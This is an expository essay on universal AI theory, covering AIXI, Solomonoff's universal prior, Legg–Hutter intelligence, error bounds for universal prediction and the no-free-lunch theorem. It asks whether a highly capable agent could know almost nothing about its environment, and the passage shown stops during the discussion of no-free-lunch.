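# Can a superintelligent agent be very capable while knowing almost nothing about its environment?

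## What is a universal agent, and what does it know at the start?

A universal agent is a theoretical decision-maker designed to act in any environment that a computer program could simulate, with no advance information about which one it will face. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's 1960s method for predicting unknown sequences with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing actions under uncertainty. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but researchers use it as an ideal to compare real systems against. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AIXI at the far end of a scale that passes through human-level AI and then superintelligence, defined there as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task.

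What makes AIXI interesting here is how little it starts with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The AIXI Architecture* describes an agent that begins its life "without any knowledge of the environment it lives in". Yet on the standard formal measure of intelligence, no agent scores higher. It's tempting to conclude that enough intelligence makes knowledge dispensable. Whether that follows depends on what "knowing almost nothing" means, and people use the phrase for at least three different situations:

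- The agent has no specific facts at the start. It has no information about gravity, English or the rules of chess, though it may go on to learn all of them.
- The agent has seen little data so far. It may be a superb learner, but it has had ten observations and not ten billion.
- The agent never forms a model at all. It acts well, for as long as you care to watch, and nothing inside it would let you work out the consequences of its actions.

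AIXI fits only the first description. It starts with no facts, but after years of camera input it no longer lacks data, and it certainly has models. Hutter (2012) points out in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI stores its entire history and that short programs fitting this history guide its behaviour. He is willing to call those programs knowledge.

Most arguments about such agents concern only one of these three situations. Having no facts at the start is the issue in debates about whether AIXI's starting probabilities are already a kind of knowledge, and whether an agent that acts needs to know more in advance than one that only predicts. Limits on how many mistakes a predictor makes while learning concern an agent with little data so far, as do claims about how much a very clever system could infer from a few observations, or how far computing power could make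 up for missing data. Whether an agent must acquire a model to succeed is a question about never having one. Experiments in which a program learns a game without the rules mostly test the absence of facts at the start, since the program usually gets to play a great many games. The broad claim that general intelligence suffices without knowledge of the world or access to it mixes all three situations, which is part of why it's hard to assess.

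### Actions, observations and rewards

In the formal setting, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. In each cycle, the agent sends an action to the environment, which sends back an observation and a numerical reward, together called a percept. The environment is everything that receives the agent's actions and returns percepts.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a small game. A machine tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. A player who guesses right keeps both coins. The guess is the action, the state of the coins is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess "one" every time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may be better, and a sensible player would eventually notice and switch.

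The agent needs some standard of success. The designer could build in a goal, but then the agent would have only that goal. Explaining the goal in language would require an agent that already understands language. Legg and Hutter instead use reward, as animal trainers do. The agent always tries to collect reward, and whoever designs the environment decides what earns it, so the agent has to discover the task along with everything else.

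The history is the full record of actions and percepts so far, $a_1o_1r_1a_2o_2r_2\ldots$ A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. Formally, an environment is a rule $\mu$ that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. This definition allows the next percept to depend on something the agent did a million cycles ago, and it allows environments that change their behavior over time or contain other people. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$, written $V^\pi_\mu$, is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ in $\mu$.

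An agent that knows $\mu$ can work through the possible futures and take the action with the highest expected reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls this informed agent AI$\mu$ and regards its optimality as obvious. The problem becomes difficult when the agent doesn't know $\mu$.

### Updating beliefs: an example with two environments

An agent that doesn't know its environment can list the environments it might be in and give each a probability before it has observed anything. These starting probabilities are its prior. After each percept, it shifts probability towards the environments that made that percept likely.

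Returning to the coin game, suppose there are two candidates, with numbers chosen only for illustration. In the first, the coins are fair, so one head has probability 0.5 and two heads 0.25. In the second, each coin lands heads with probability 0.8, so one head has probability 0.32 and two heads 0.64. The agent starts out 80% confident that the coins are fair.

Its forecast is a weighted average over both candidates. For two heads it is $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.328$, and for one head $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.464$, so it guesses "one". Both coins come up heads. The biased candidate accounted for 0.128 of the 0.328, so its new probability is $0.128/0.328$, or about 0.39. Then both coins come up heads again.

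| Observations so far | Probability that the coins are biased | Forecast for one head | Forecast for two heads | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.464 | 0.328 | One |
| Two heads, once | 0.39 | 0.430 | 0.402 | One |
| Two heads, twice | 0.62 | 0.388 | 0.492 | Two |

After two rounds the agent changes its guess, though it is still far from certain about the coins. Its policy is the best response to the average of the candidates, so it never has to settle on one.

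Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, a website with demonstrations of such agents, gives the general rule. If $w_\nu$ is the current probability of environment $\nu$, and $\xi$ is the weighted average of all the candidates, then after percept $e$ the agent replaces each weight as follows:

$$w_\nu \leftarrow \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, and an agent that follows it is a Bayesian agent. The rule updates each candidate's weight by multiplying it, so a candidate that starts with zero weight stays at zero. If the coins alternate between two heads and none, the agent in the example will never find out, because that possibility isn't on its list. It will become increasingly confident in whichever of its two wrong candidates fits the data less badly.

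An agent meant for unknown environments therefore needs a very long list, and some principled way of spreading probability over it.

### The universal prior

Solomonoff's answer was to put every computer program on the list. This is easiest to see in plain prediction, where the task is to guess how a string of bits continues, with no actions to choose.

Each hypothesis is a program that prints a string. Programs are themselves strings of bits, and they run on some fixed universal computer $U$, the reference machine, which plays the role of a programming language. A program of length $\ell$ bits gets weight $2^{-\ell}$, so every additional bit halves the weight. There is a natural picture behind the number. If you fed the machine random coin flips in place of a program, $2^{-\ell}$ is the chance that the flips would happen to spell out that particular program. (The mathematics uses a coding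 in which no program is the beginning of another, and this keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.)

The prior probability of a string $x$ is then the total weight of all the programs whose output starts with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The predictor's probability that the next bit is a 1 is the total weight of the programs that fit the data so far and print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of all the programs that fit. Suppose that only three programs fit, with lengths of 3, 5 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/32, which add up to 6/32. If the 3-bit program and one of the 5-bit programs print a 1 next, and the other 5-bit program prints a 0, then the probability of a 1 is 5/32 divided by 6/32, or 5/6. A predictor that used only the shortest program would have been certain of the 1. The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, which is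 the first obstacle to computing it.

The length of the shortest program that prints a string $x$ is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long string of random bits has high complexity, because a program can do little better than write it out in full. The shortest program contributes one of the terms in the sum, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$. No algorithm computes $K$ for every string, but an algorithm can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

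The effect is a numerical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. Legg and Hutter give the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people continue with 10, but the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. Both rules fit the data perfectly. If the program for the simple rule took 20 bits and the program for the polynomial 45 (lengths made up for the example), the simple rule would start with $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, times the weight. The polynomial would still be a candidate, and if the next number were 58, every program that printed 10 would be ruled out.

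The only change for an agent that acts is that the programs now read the agent's actions and print percepts, so each program $q$ is a complete candidate environment, again with weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Some authors, including Aslanides, give each environment $\nu$ a single weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$ instead of weighting each program. For most purposes the difference doesn't matter.

These programs are deterministic, but together they can represent a coin toss. Hutter's 2012 article treats a noisy environment as a mixture of deterministic ones. In the coin game, the fair coin becomes a large family of programs, each with its own predetermined series of tosses, and so does the biased coin. When two heads come up, they rule out three quarters of the fair family (by weight) but only 36% of the biased family. The surviving shares, 0.25 and 0.64, are the numbers used in Bayes' rule above. A universal agent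 therefore learns only by eliminating programs. The remaining programs keep their original weights, but their share of the total grows.

### AIXI

AIXI is what you get when you take the informed agent AI$\mu$ and put the weighted sum over programs in the place of the unknown $\mu$. In the version from Hutter's 2012 overview, the action in cycle $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

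This looks worse than it is, and it's best read from the right.

The last sum applies the universal prior. It adds up the weights of all programs $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, would print the percepts $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The percepts before cycle $k$ have already occurred, and those from cycle $k$ onwards are a possible future. Only programs that reproduce the actual past count, and each adds its weight to the future it predicts.

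The square bracket is the reward in that future, from the present cycle to cycle $m$, the last of the agent's life. Multiplying it by the weight of the programs that produce that future gives an expected reward, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect which action scores highest.

In the alternating sums and maxima, each sum averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. They have to alternate because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action, so its plan can specify one action if a door opens and another if it doesn't. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes this action, receives a real percept, and repeats the whole calculation.

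Looking ahead matters even in trivial environments. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle, while climbing gives none but leads to a larger reward on the way down. Starting from the first cycle, resting twice gives a total reward of $1/32 + 1/64$, or 3/64, while climbing and sliding down gives 1/4. An agent that only maximises its next reward stays at the bottom forever, unless it sometimes acts at random. An agent that plans using the alternating maxima and sums chooses to climb.

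The same formula also gives AIXI some curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that if an experiment is likely to show the agent where the reward is, the experiment has a high expected reward, so AIXI chooses it without a separate bonus for novelty. AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough about its environment, but it may not have explored enough by then.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which proposes an alternative to AIXI, defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment, the weighted average of all the candidate environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers consider AIXI a theoretical gold standard for a single learning agent, because its hypotheses arguably include the most general environments possible.

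### A measure of intelligence with AIXI at the top

Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to people, dogs and chess computers alike. They read through dozens of informal definitions and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The formal version, which now goes by the name of Legg–Hutter intelligence, is

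$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^\pi_\mu$$

Here $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, a limit that keeps the sums finite. The formula multiplies the policy's expected reward in each environment by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complex, then adds up the results.

An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations, because that learner can learn some regularity in almost every environment.

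Now compare $\Upsilon$ with what AIXI does. AIXI picks the policy with the highest expected reward when the environment is drawn from the universal prior. Expected reward under a mixture is just the weighted average of the expected rewards in its members, and that weighted average is $\Upsilon$. Minor technical differences aside, the measure and the agent's objective are the same quantity, so no agent can beat AIXI on it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the equivalence as a formal proposition and remarks that a closely related one is "not surprising", given how the measure was set up. The history points the same way: Legg and Hutter derived $\Upsilon$ from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to mirror AIXI's equations. (The score also depends on the choice of reference machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that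 the dependence can be drastic.)

AIXI's top rank therefore follows from definitions, not from observing how agents perform. The ranking is also based on average performance, so the top agent can still do badly in a particular case. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty \$10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" Saying "Yes" earns the player the note. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player says "Yes", but this time the stranger pulls out a gun and shoots the player. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might have said "No" and lived. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer because it was the right bet given what the player knew.

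The ranking averages an agent's performance over all computable environments. A fact about our world, such as that fire burns, helps in some of them and is useless or misleading in others, so knowing it adds little to an agent's average, just as skill at chess adds little to Deep Blue's. The top-ranked agent's lack of such knowledge therefore isn't evidence that an agent in our world could do without it.

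### What AIXI has before its first observation

Hutter's 2003 article calls AIXI parameter-free and says it assumes only that the environment follows some computable probability distribution. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more cautiously calls it "nearly parameter-free". Genewein and colleagues count three core assumptions: a computable environment, the universal prior, and a time horizon or discounting scheme. The list is longer if it includes everything the formula needs to be well defined.

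- The environment is computable. This is a weak condition by the standards of the field, since most learning theory also requires that the environment doesn't change over time, or that its present state contains everything relevant about the past. Random events are allowed as long as their probabilities are computable, and Legg and Hutter see no evidence that the physical universe breaks the rule. One awkward case is that AIXI isn't computable itself, so a world with another AIXI in it is not among its hypotheses. Nor is a world that contains AIXI as one of its parts.
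- Simple environments are likelier than complex ones, by a factor of two for every bit. Hutter is explicit that he has in mind a world which is noisy in its details but whose rules compress very well.
- There is a reference machine. Without one, "program length" has no meaning. Hutter treats the choice as a minor detail, because any universal machine can imitate any other with the help of a fixed-length interpreter program. Others think that it matters a good deal.
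- There is a reward signal, and the agent can tell which part of its input is the reward. It doesn't know what will produce reward, but it doesn't have to work out that reward is the thing to pursue. *Value Under Ignorance* extends AIXI to more general utility functions, which changes what the agent pursues without removing the need to specify it.
- The sets of possible actions and percepts are fixed and finite. The agent has the alphabet, so to speak, and no idea what any of the letters mean. Hutter pictures something like video input, with around $2^{16}$ bits for an action and percept together and a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles. There are then some $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent will never see more than a sliver of them, and will rarely see the same one twice.
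- There is a time horizon, or else a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Hutter calls this the one nontrivial choice in the definition. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring at 0.2 per cycle and then earns 1.0. After 100 cycles the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 cycles it's 900 against 936. Which of them is better depends on a number that someone has to supply.
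- Computation is unlimited. The formula sums over infinitely many programs, some of which never finish, and the cost of even approximating it is enormous.

None of these is a fact about our world in the way the boiling point of water is, so it is fair to say that AIXI starts with quite a lot of structure but no specific facts.

Even with that structure, Hutter expects no useful output until the number of cycles exceeds the typical length of an input and output, which is roughly 65,000 by his own figures. In the 2012 article he imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain. It has to learn vision, language and motor control from scratch, and without a teacher at the beginning it would run out of battery. So even AIXI's inventor pictures an agent that could become capable at almost anything if someone looks after it while it learns, not one that is highly capable while it still knows nothing.

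A designer could also give the agent extra knowledge at the start. Hutter thinks this knowledge need not be built into AIXI, because the designer can present it as an ordinary observation in the first few cycles, in almost any format. An environment $\mu$ that is complicated on its own may be simple given an encyclopedia $z$. The length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that may consult $z$, written $K(\mu|z)$, can be far smaller than $K(\mu)$. This makes the line between prior and acquired knowledge rather blurry. The designer could even put special-purpose algorithms into that first observation, and Hutter admits that it would then be cheating to say that AIXI contains none.

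### Trained systems and untrained ones

Genewein and colleagues argue that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a language model's architecture and training procedure before any training has happened. A trained model has already read much of the internet, while AIXI starts with no data. The fair test of intelligence is the average score over a whole lifetime of learning. To compare AIXI with a trained model instead, one should first give AIXI the same training data as part of its history.

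Psychologists have long distinguished between what someone knows and how well they learn. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster in many ways, but the adult avoids mistakes that the child has had no chance to learn about. They conclude that handling a difficult problem immediately depends on experience, while handling it in the very long run may take little intelligence, since blind trial and error can eventually succeed. On their account, intelligence lies in how quickly an agent adapts. An untrained AIXI is like a gifted newborn and a trained language model is like a well-read adult, so a quiz would mostly measure what each had already learned.

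Genewein and colleagues allow that a more specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network with its usual training method, may outperform AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, even when both have the same data. They guarantee that AIXI will eventually do better as the set of tasks broadens towards all computable ones. But this guarantee holds only when AIXI has also had all of the training data, so it can no longer be said to know almost nothing.

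## How many mistakes does a universal predictor make while learning?

A universal predictor starts with no facts about the sequence, so it will make mistakes while it learns. The number of mistakes depends mostly on the length of the shortest program that describes whatever produces the sequence. If that program is short, the predictor makes few mistakes, even if the sequence runs forever. Solomonoff published the method in 1964 and proved the main theorem in 1978. The theorem concerns pure prediction, where a guess has no effect on what comes next.

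### Without noise, at most one mistake per bit

Suppose some program prints an endless string of bits, and the predictor has to guess each bit before seeing it. It guesses the bit predicted by the programs with more total weight, counting only those that still fit the data.

Suppose the guess is wrong. The programs that predicted it held at least half of the remaining weight, and the new bit rules them all out, so each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. The total was at most 1 at the start, so after $m$ mistakes at most $2^{-m}$ remains. But the new bits never rule out the shortest correct program, which has weight $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its length. Therefore $2^{-K} \le 2^{-m}$, and $m$ can't be larger than $K$.

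In the earlier example with three surviving programs, the predictor assigned probability 5/6 to the next bit being 1. If the bit is 0 instead, that single mistake eliminates five-sixths of the weight and leaves one program.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* gives the same limit of at most $K(x)$ errors on a deterministic binary sequence $x$. If a 20-bit program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most 20 errors, however long the sequence is. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give a similar bound for a predictor that picks its guesses at random, in proportion to its probabilities. They show that the probability it gives to wrong bits adds up to at most $K(x) \ln 2$ over all time, so it makes at most about $0.69K(x)$ errors on average.

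### With noise: Solomonoff's theorem

Most real sequences are partly random, and nobody can call every toss of a fair coin. The sensible comparison is then with an informed predictor, which knows the true probabilities $\mu$ from the start. Solomonoff's theorem limits how far the universal predictor's probabilities can stray from the true ones:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\Big[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

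Here $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before time $t$, and $\mathbf{E}$ averages over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that calculates $\mu$'s probabilities. The factor in front is about 0.35. (The exact statement has a further constant, which is the same for every $\mu$.)

The proof, which Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets out in a few lines, needs only one fact about the universal prior. The true distribution $\mu$ is one of the candidates, with weight at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so for every string $x$

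$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x).$$

If $\mu$ gives a string $x$ a probability of one in a thousand, and $K(\mu)$ is 10 bits, the universal predictor $\xi$ gives $x$ a probability of at least about one in a million. In general, the natural logarithm of $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$, however long $x$ is.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so this logarithm is a sum with one term per prediction. On average, each term equals the relative entropy between the true and predicted probabilities, a measure of how much the two distributions differ that is never negative. The expected total over all predictions is therefore at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$. By a known inequality, the relative entropy for one bit is at least twice the squared difference between the true and predicted probabilities, so the expected sum of squared differences is at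 most half that bound, as the theorem states.

An infinite sum of squares can only be finite if the squares shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities. The sum also limits the number of bad predictions. For a $\mu$ with a 1,000-bit program, the squares add up to at most 347. Each prediction that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so on average there can be no more than about 34,700 of them. This limit holds over an infinite future, though it is fairly loose for a program the length of a short paragraph.

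Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends the theorem to any finite set of symbols and to other lists of candidates. When the squared differences are summed over all the symbols, the limit on their average total is $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the starting weight of the true candidate. With the universal prior, this limit is $K(\mu)\ln 2$. In the coin game described earlier, the agent gave the biased coins a starting weight of 0.2. If the coins are biased, the squared differences over all rounds add up to at most $\ln 5$, or about 1.6, on average. The first forecast contributes about 0.15 to this total.

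### From probabilities to wrong guesses

Convergence of probabilities doesn't quite determine how many guesses will be wrong. Hutter points out that Solomonoff's theorem would still hold if the informed predictor's chance of error at step $n$ fell like $1/n^2$ and the universal predictor's fell like $1/n$. The informed predictor would then make finitely many errors and the universal one infinitely many.

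Hutter's own bound rules this out. Let $E_\mu$ be the expected number of mistakes by an informed predictor that always guesses the likelier bit, and $E_\xi$ the number by a universal predictor that does the same with its own probabilities. Then

$$E_\xi < E_\mu + H + \sqrt{4E_\mu H + H^2},$$

where $H$ is the total relative entropy from the proof, at most about $K(\mu)\ln 2$. For large $E_\mu$, the excess grows like the square root of $E_\mu$. With a 1,000-bit program for $\mu$, the formula gives these limits:

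| Mistakes by the informed predictor | Limit on extra mistakes | Extra mistakes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 250% |
| 100,000 | 17,400 | 17% |
| 10,000,000 | 167,000 | 1.7% |

In the first row, the halving argument gives a sharper limit of 1,000. The extra mistakes keep increasing but soon become a small fraction of the total. The same formula holds if you replace the informed predictor with any other predictor, including one that no computer could run. So no predictor beats the universal predictor by a wide margin on a computable source, at least in the long run.

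The long run can be quite long, though. Hutter describes a betting game in which a dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white. The dealer chooses which die to roll by a fixed rule the player doesn't know. Each round costs \$3, and a correct guess of the colour pays \$5, so the player breaks even with two wrong guesses in five. Someone who knows the rule always bets on the likelier colour, is wrong a third of the time, and earns an average of about 33 cents per round.

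The universal predictor has to work out the rule from noisy results. Hutter's formula guarantees an expected profit after about 229 rounds for each bit of the rule's length, or about 2,300 rounds for a 10-bit rule. If each die were a single colour, the halving argument would guarantee a profit after 2.5 rounds per bit. With noise, the guaranteed profit comes about 90 times later, although Hutter notes that the predictor may reach an expected profit sooner than the formula guarantees.

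The square-root term also overestimates the extra mistakes in a game like this one. Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that if the true probabilities of the options always differ by at least a fixed margin, the universal predictor makes only finitely many more mistakes than the informed one. In the dice game, the margin is always a third. The extra mistakes can continue indefinitely only if the options are sometimes almost equally likely, and then guessing the less likely option is hardly worse than guessing the more likely one.

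### An exchange rate between knowledge and mistakes

If the shortest program for a deterministic sequence is 10,000 bits long, about the size of 1,250 characters of plain text, a universal predictor with no other information makes at most about 10,000 mistakes on the sequence.

Now suppose that the predictor starts with prior knowledge $z$, which supplies 9,000 of those bits. The theorem's limit then depends on the length of the shortest program that can use $z$. This is only about 1,000 bits, so the limit falls to roughly 1,000 mistakes. Each bit of relevant prior knowledge therefore lowers the limit by about one mistake.

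The designer can supply $z$ as an early observation, as with AIXI, or give it to the candidate programs as an extra input. The second method gives more weight to environments that are easy to describe using $z$. Rathmanner and Hutter find the two methods nearly equivalent in theory. Useless knowledge does little harm, because a program can ignore the extra input.

Information is relevant only to the extent that it shortens the program for this particular sequence. A physics textbook may take up millions of bits on a disk, but if the sequence is a record of chess moves, the textbook might shorten the program by almost nothing. The reduction in mistakes per relevant bit also applies to the guaranteed maximum, not necessarily to the actual count. A predictor without $z$ might guess many of the missing bits correctly by luck, and then $z$ prevents fewer than 9,000 mistakes.

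Still, no method could get a better rate on every sequence. For any predictor that always commits to a guess, we can build a 10,000-bit string by writing down the opposite of each guess, so that the predictor gets every bit wrong. That string has a program of little more than 10,000 bits, since a program can contain the whole string and print it. If the bits come from a fair coin instead, every predictor gets about 5,000 of them wrong on average, regardless of its computing power.

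I think that's the most useful thing the theorem contributes to the question of intelligence without knowledge.

Unlimited computing power can only keep the universal predictor's number of mistakes close to the number of bits it is missing. The predictor still has to learn those bits.

Knowledge gained during learning lowers the limit on errors at the same rate as knowledge supplied beforehand. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that repeatedly shows the same complicated picture, whose shortest program is about a million bits long. At the start, the limit on errors is on the order of a million. After one showing, a program that can read the history needs only a short instruction to copy the picture, so the limit on all future errors drops to almost nothing. A predictor that starts without facts is therefore at a disadvantage only until the data supply them, but without data the disadvantage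 remains.

### What changing the reference machine costs

All of these limits depend on the reference machine, and the invariance theorem restricts how much. Let $U$ and $V$ be two universal machines, and let $c$ be the length in bits of a translator that lets $V$ run programs written for $U$. Then for every string $x$

$$K_V(x) \le K_U(x) + c.$$

Putting the translator in front of the shortest $U$-program for $x$ gives a $V$-program for $x$, so the shortest $V$-program can be no longer than this one. The constant $c$ depends on the two machines but not on $x$.

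If the translator takes 2,000 bits, the sequence with a 10,000-bit program on $U$ has a program of at most 12,000 bits on $V$. Switching machines therefore raises the limit on mistakes by at most about 2,000. Over ten million predictions, the limit on the error rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The choice between $U$ and $V$ matters a great deal over 500 predictions. If a sequence has a 20-bit program on $U$, the predictor is guaranteed at least 480 correct guesses out of 500. On $V$ the limit could be as high as 2,020 mistakes, which is more than the number of guesses, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the predictor may still do well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* makes the general point that when the shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than $m$ errors in the first $m$ predictions.

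Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any short string, and any continuation you like, some reference machine makes the universal predictor expect that continuation. They regard such machines as rigged, though which machines count as natural is a disputed question. Their practical remedy is to put prior knowledge in front of the sequence, in the extreme case all of science. The combined string is then so long that the choice of machine makes little difference. This seems right, but it rescues the short-data case by giving up the premise that the predictor starts with no facts. (The invariance theorem also covers only prediction, and nobody has found a counterpart for AIXI.)

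### What the limits don't cover

A limit on the total number of mistakes doesn't determine when they happen. For example, a source might print a billion zeros, then 10,000 bits with no pattern, then zeros forever. Its shortest program is only a little longer than 10,000 bits, and the number of mistakes stays well within the theorem's limit. But the predictor makes nearly all of them after a billion predictions that were almost all correct. It also can't calculate how many mistakes remain, because $K$ is uncomputable.

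Rathmanner and Hutter connect this with David Hume's objection that induction assumes the future will resemble the past. Their limit on future errors doesn't require that assumption. It depends on the number of bits needed to describe the true source given the history so far, which is small if the future resembles the past and large otherwise. Mathematically, that's a fair answer to Hume, but it doesn't let the predictor determine which case it is in.

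After $n$ consecutive ones, the universal predictor gives a zero a probability of roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the complexity of the number $n$. A zero is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that such increases would mostly disappear for an observer who had lost exact count of the ones.

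Counting mistakes also gives them all equal weight. Hutter generalises the bounds so that each combination of guess and outcome can have its own loss. The results keep the same form, provided only that losses have an upper limit. If one wrong guess can cause a million times the loss of an ordinary one, the bound on total loss has to allow for that. The setting also assumes that the sequence continues after every mistake, so the predictor can always learn from it. This isn't guaranteed for an agent whose mistakes can destroy it.

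Finally, the theorem requires a computable source. Without that condition, the universal predictor can be wrong every time, as it is on the sequence in which each bit is the opposite of its guess. No program prints this sequence, because no program can calculate the guesses.

Less adversarial exceptions cause far fewer errors. Hutter shows that if the true source isn't among the candidates, but its total relative entropy from one of them never exceeds $c$, the error bound rises by only $c$. A coin whose probability of heads is an uncomputable number is slightly harder, since every computable candidate eventually diverges from it. Rathmanner and Hutter handle this case by comparing the universal predictor with Pierre-Simon Laplace's simple computable rule, which estimates the chance of heads from the tosses so far. The universal predictor's total relative entropy exceeds that of Laplace's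 rule by at most $\ln 2$ times the length of a program for the rule. Over a million tosses, the total for Laplace's rule is at most about 14, the same amount that a 20-bit program would add.

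## Is a universal prior itself a kind of knowledge?

The universal predictor makes few mistakes when its prior gives the true source a reasonable weight. That weight can't come from observation, because the prior comes first. People disagree about whether what the prior contributes is knowledge of the world.

The disagreement goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Logic alone doesn't, because we can suppose without contradiction that bread, which has always fed us, will poison us tomorrow. Experience doesn't either, because inferring from induction's past success that it will keep working is itself an induction.

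Nelson Goodman added a second problem in 1954. Even someone who is sure that past patterns will continue has to decide which patterns. Goodman invented the word "grue" to show this. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date, say 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well, but the second implies that emeralds dug up in 2050 will be blue.

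Updating by Bayes' rule leaves the odds between the two hypotheses unchanged, because both give the same probability to every emerald so far and each update multiplies their weights by the same number. An agent that starts out favouring green by a thousand to one will still favour it by a thousand to one after a billion emeralds. When two continuations both fit the data, any preference between them has to come from the prior.

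### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s, David Wolpert formalized this kind of doubt as a theorem about machine learning. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates it with an example. On each of three mornings, you guess whether your oatmeal will be tasty, using only how it tasted on the earlier mornings. The three mornings can turn out in eight ways. The table shows the number of wrong guesses for three rules, all of which guess "yes" on the first morning.

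| Answers | Always guess "yes" | Guess the same as yesterday | Guess the opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Yes, yes, no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes, no, yes | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Yes, no, no | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No, yes, yes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No, yes, no | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| No, no, yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No, no, no | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total out of 24** | **12** | **12** | **12** |

Each rule makes no errors in one row, one error in three rows, two errors in three rows and three errors in one row. The same is true of all 128 possible rules, because whatever a rule guesses on a given morning, the guess is wrong in half of the remaining possibilities. If all eight rows are equally likely, every rule has an expected error rate of 50%. A hundred tasty breakfasts beforehand would not change this, as long as the next three mornings still had eight equally likely outcomes.

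Wolpert's theorem covers classification, where a learner sees some labelled examples and then labels new cases. Averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, every learner gets half of the new yes/no cases wrong, so Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On his reading, even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-back data, is no more justified than choosing the method that does worst.

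The result depends on giving every labelling the same probability. The labels are then like tosses of a fair coin, so past labels carry no information about new ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that a thousand years of blue skies would then leave a green sky tomorrow just as likely as a blue one.

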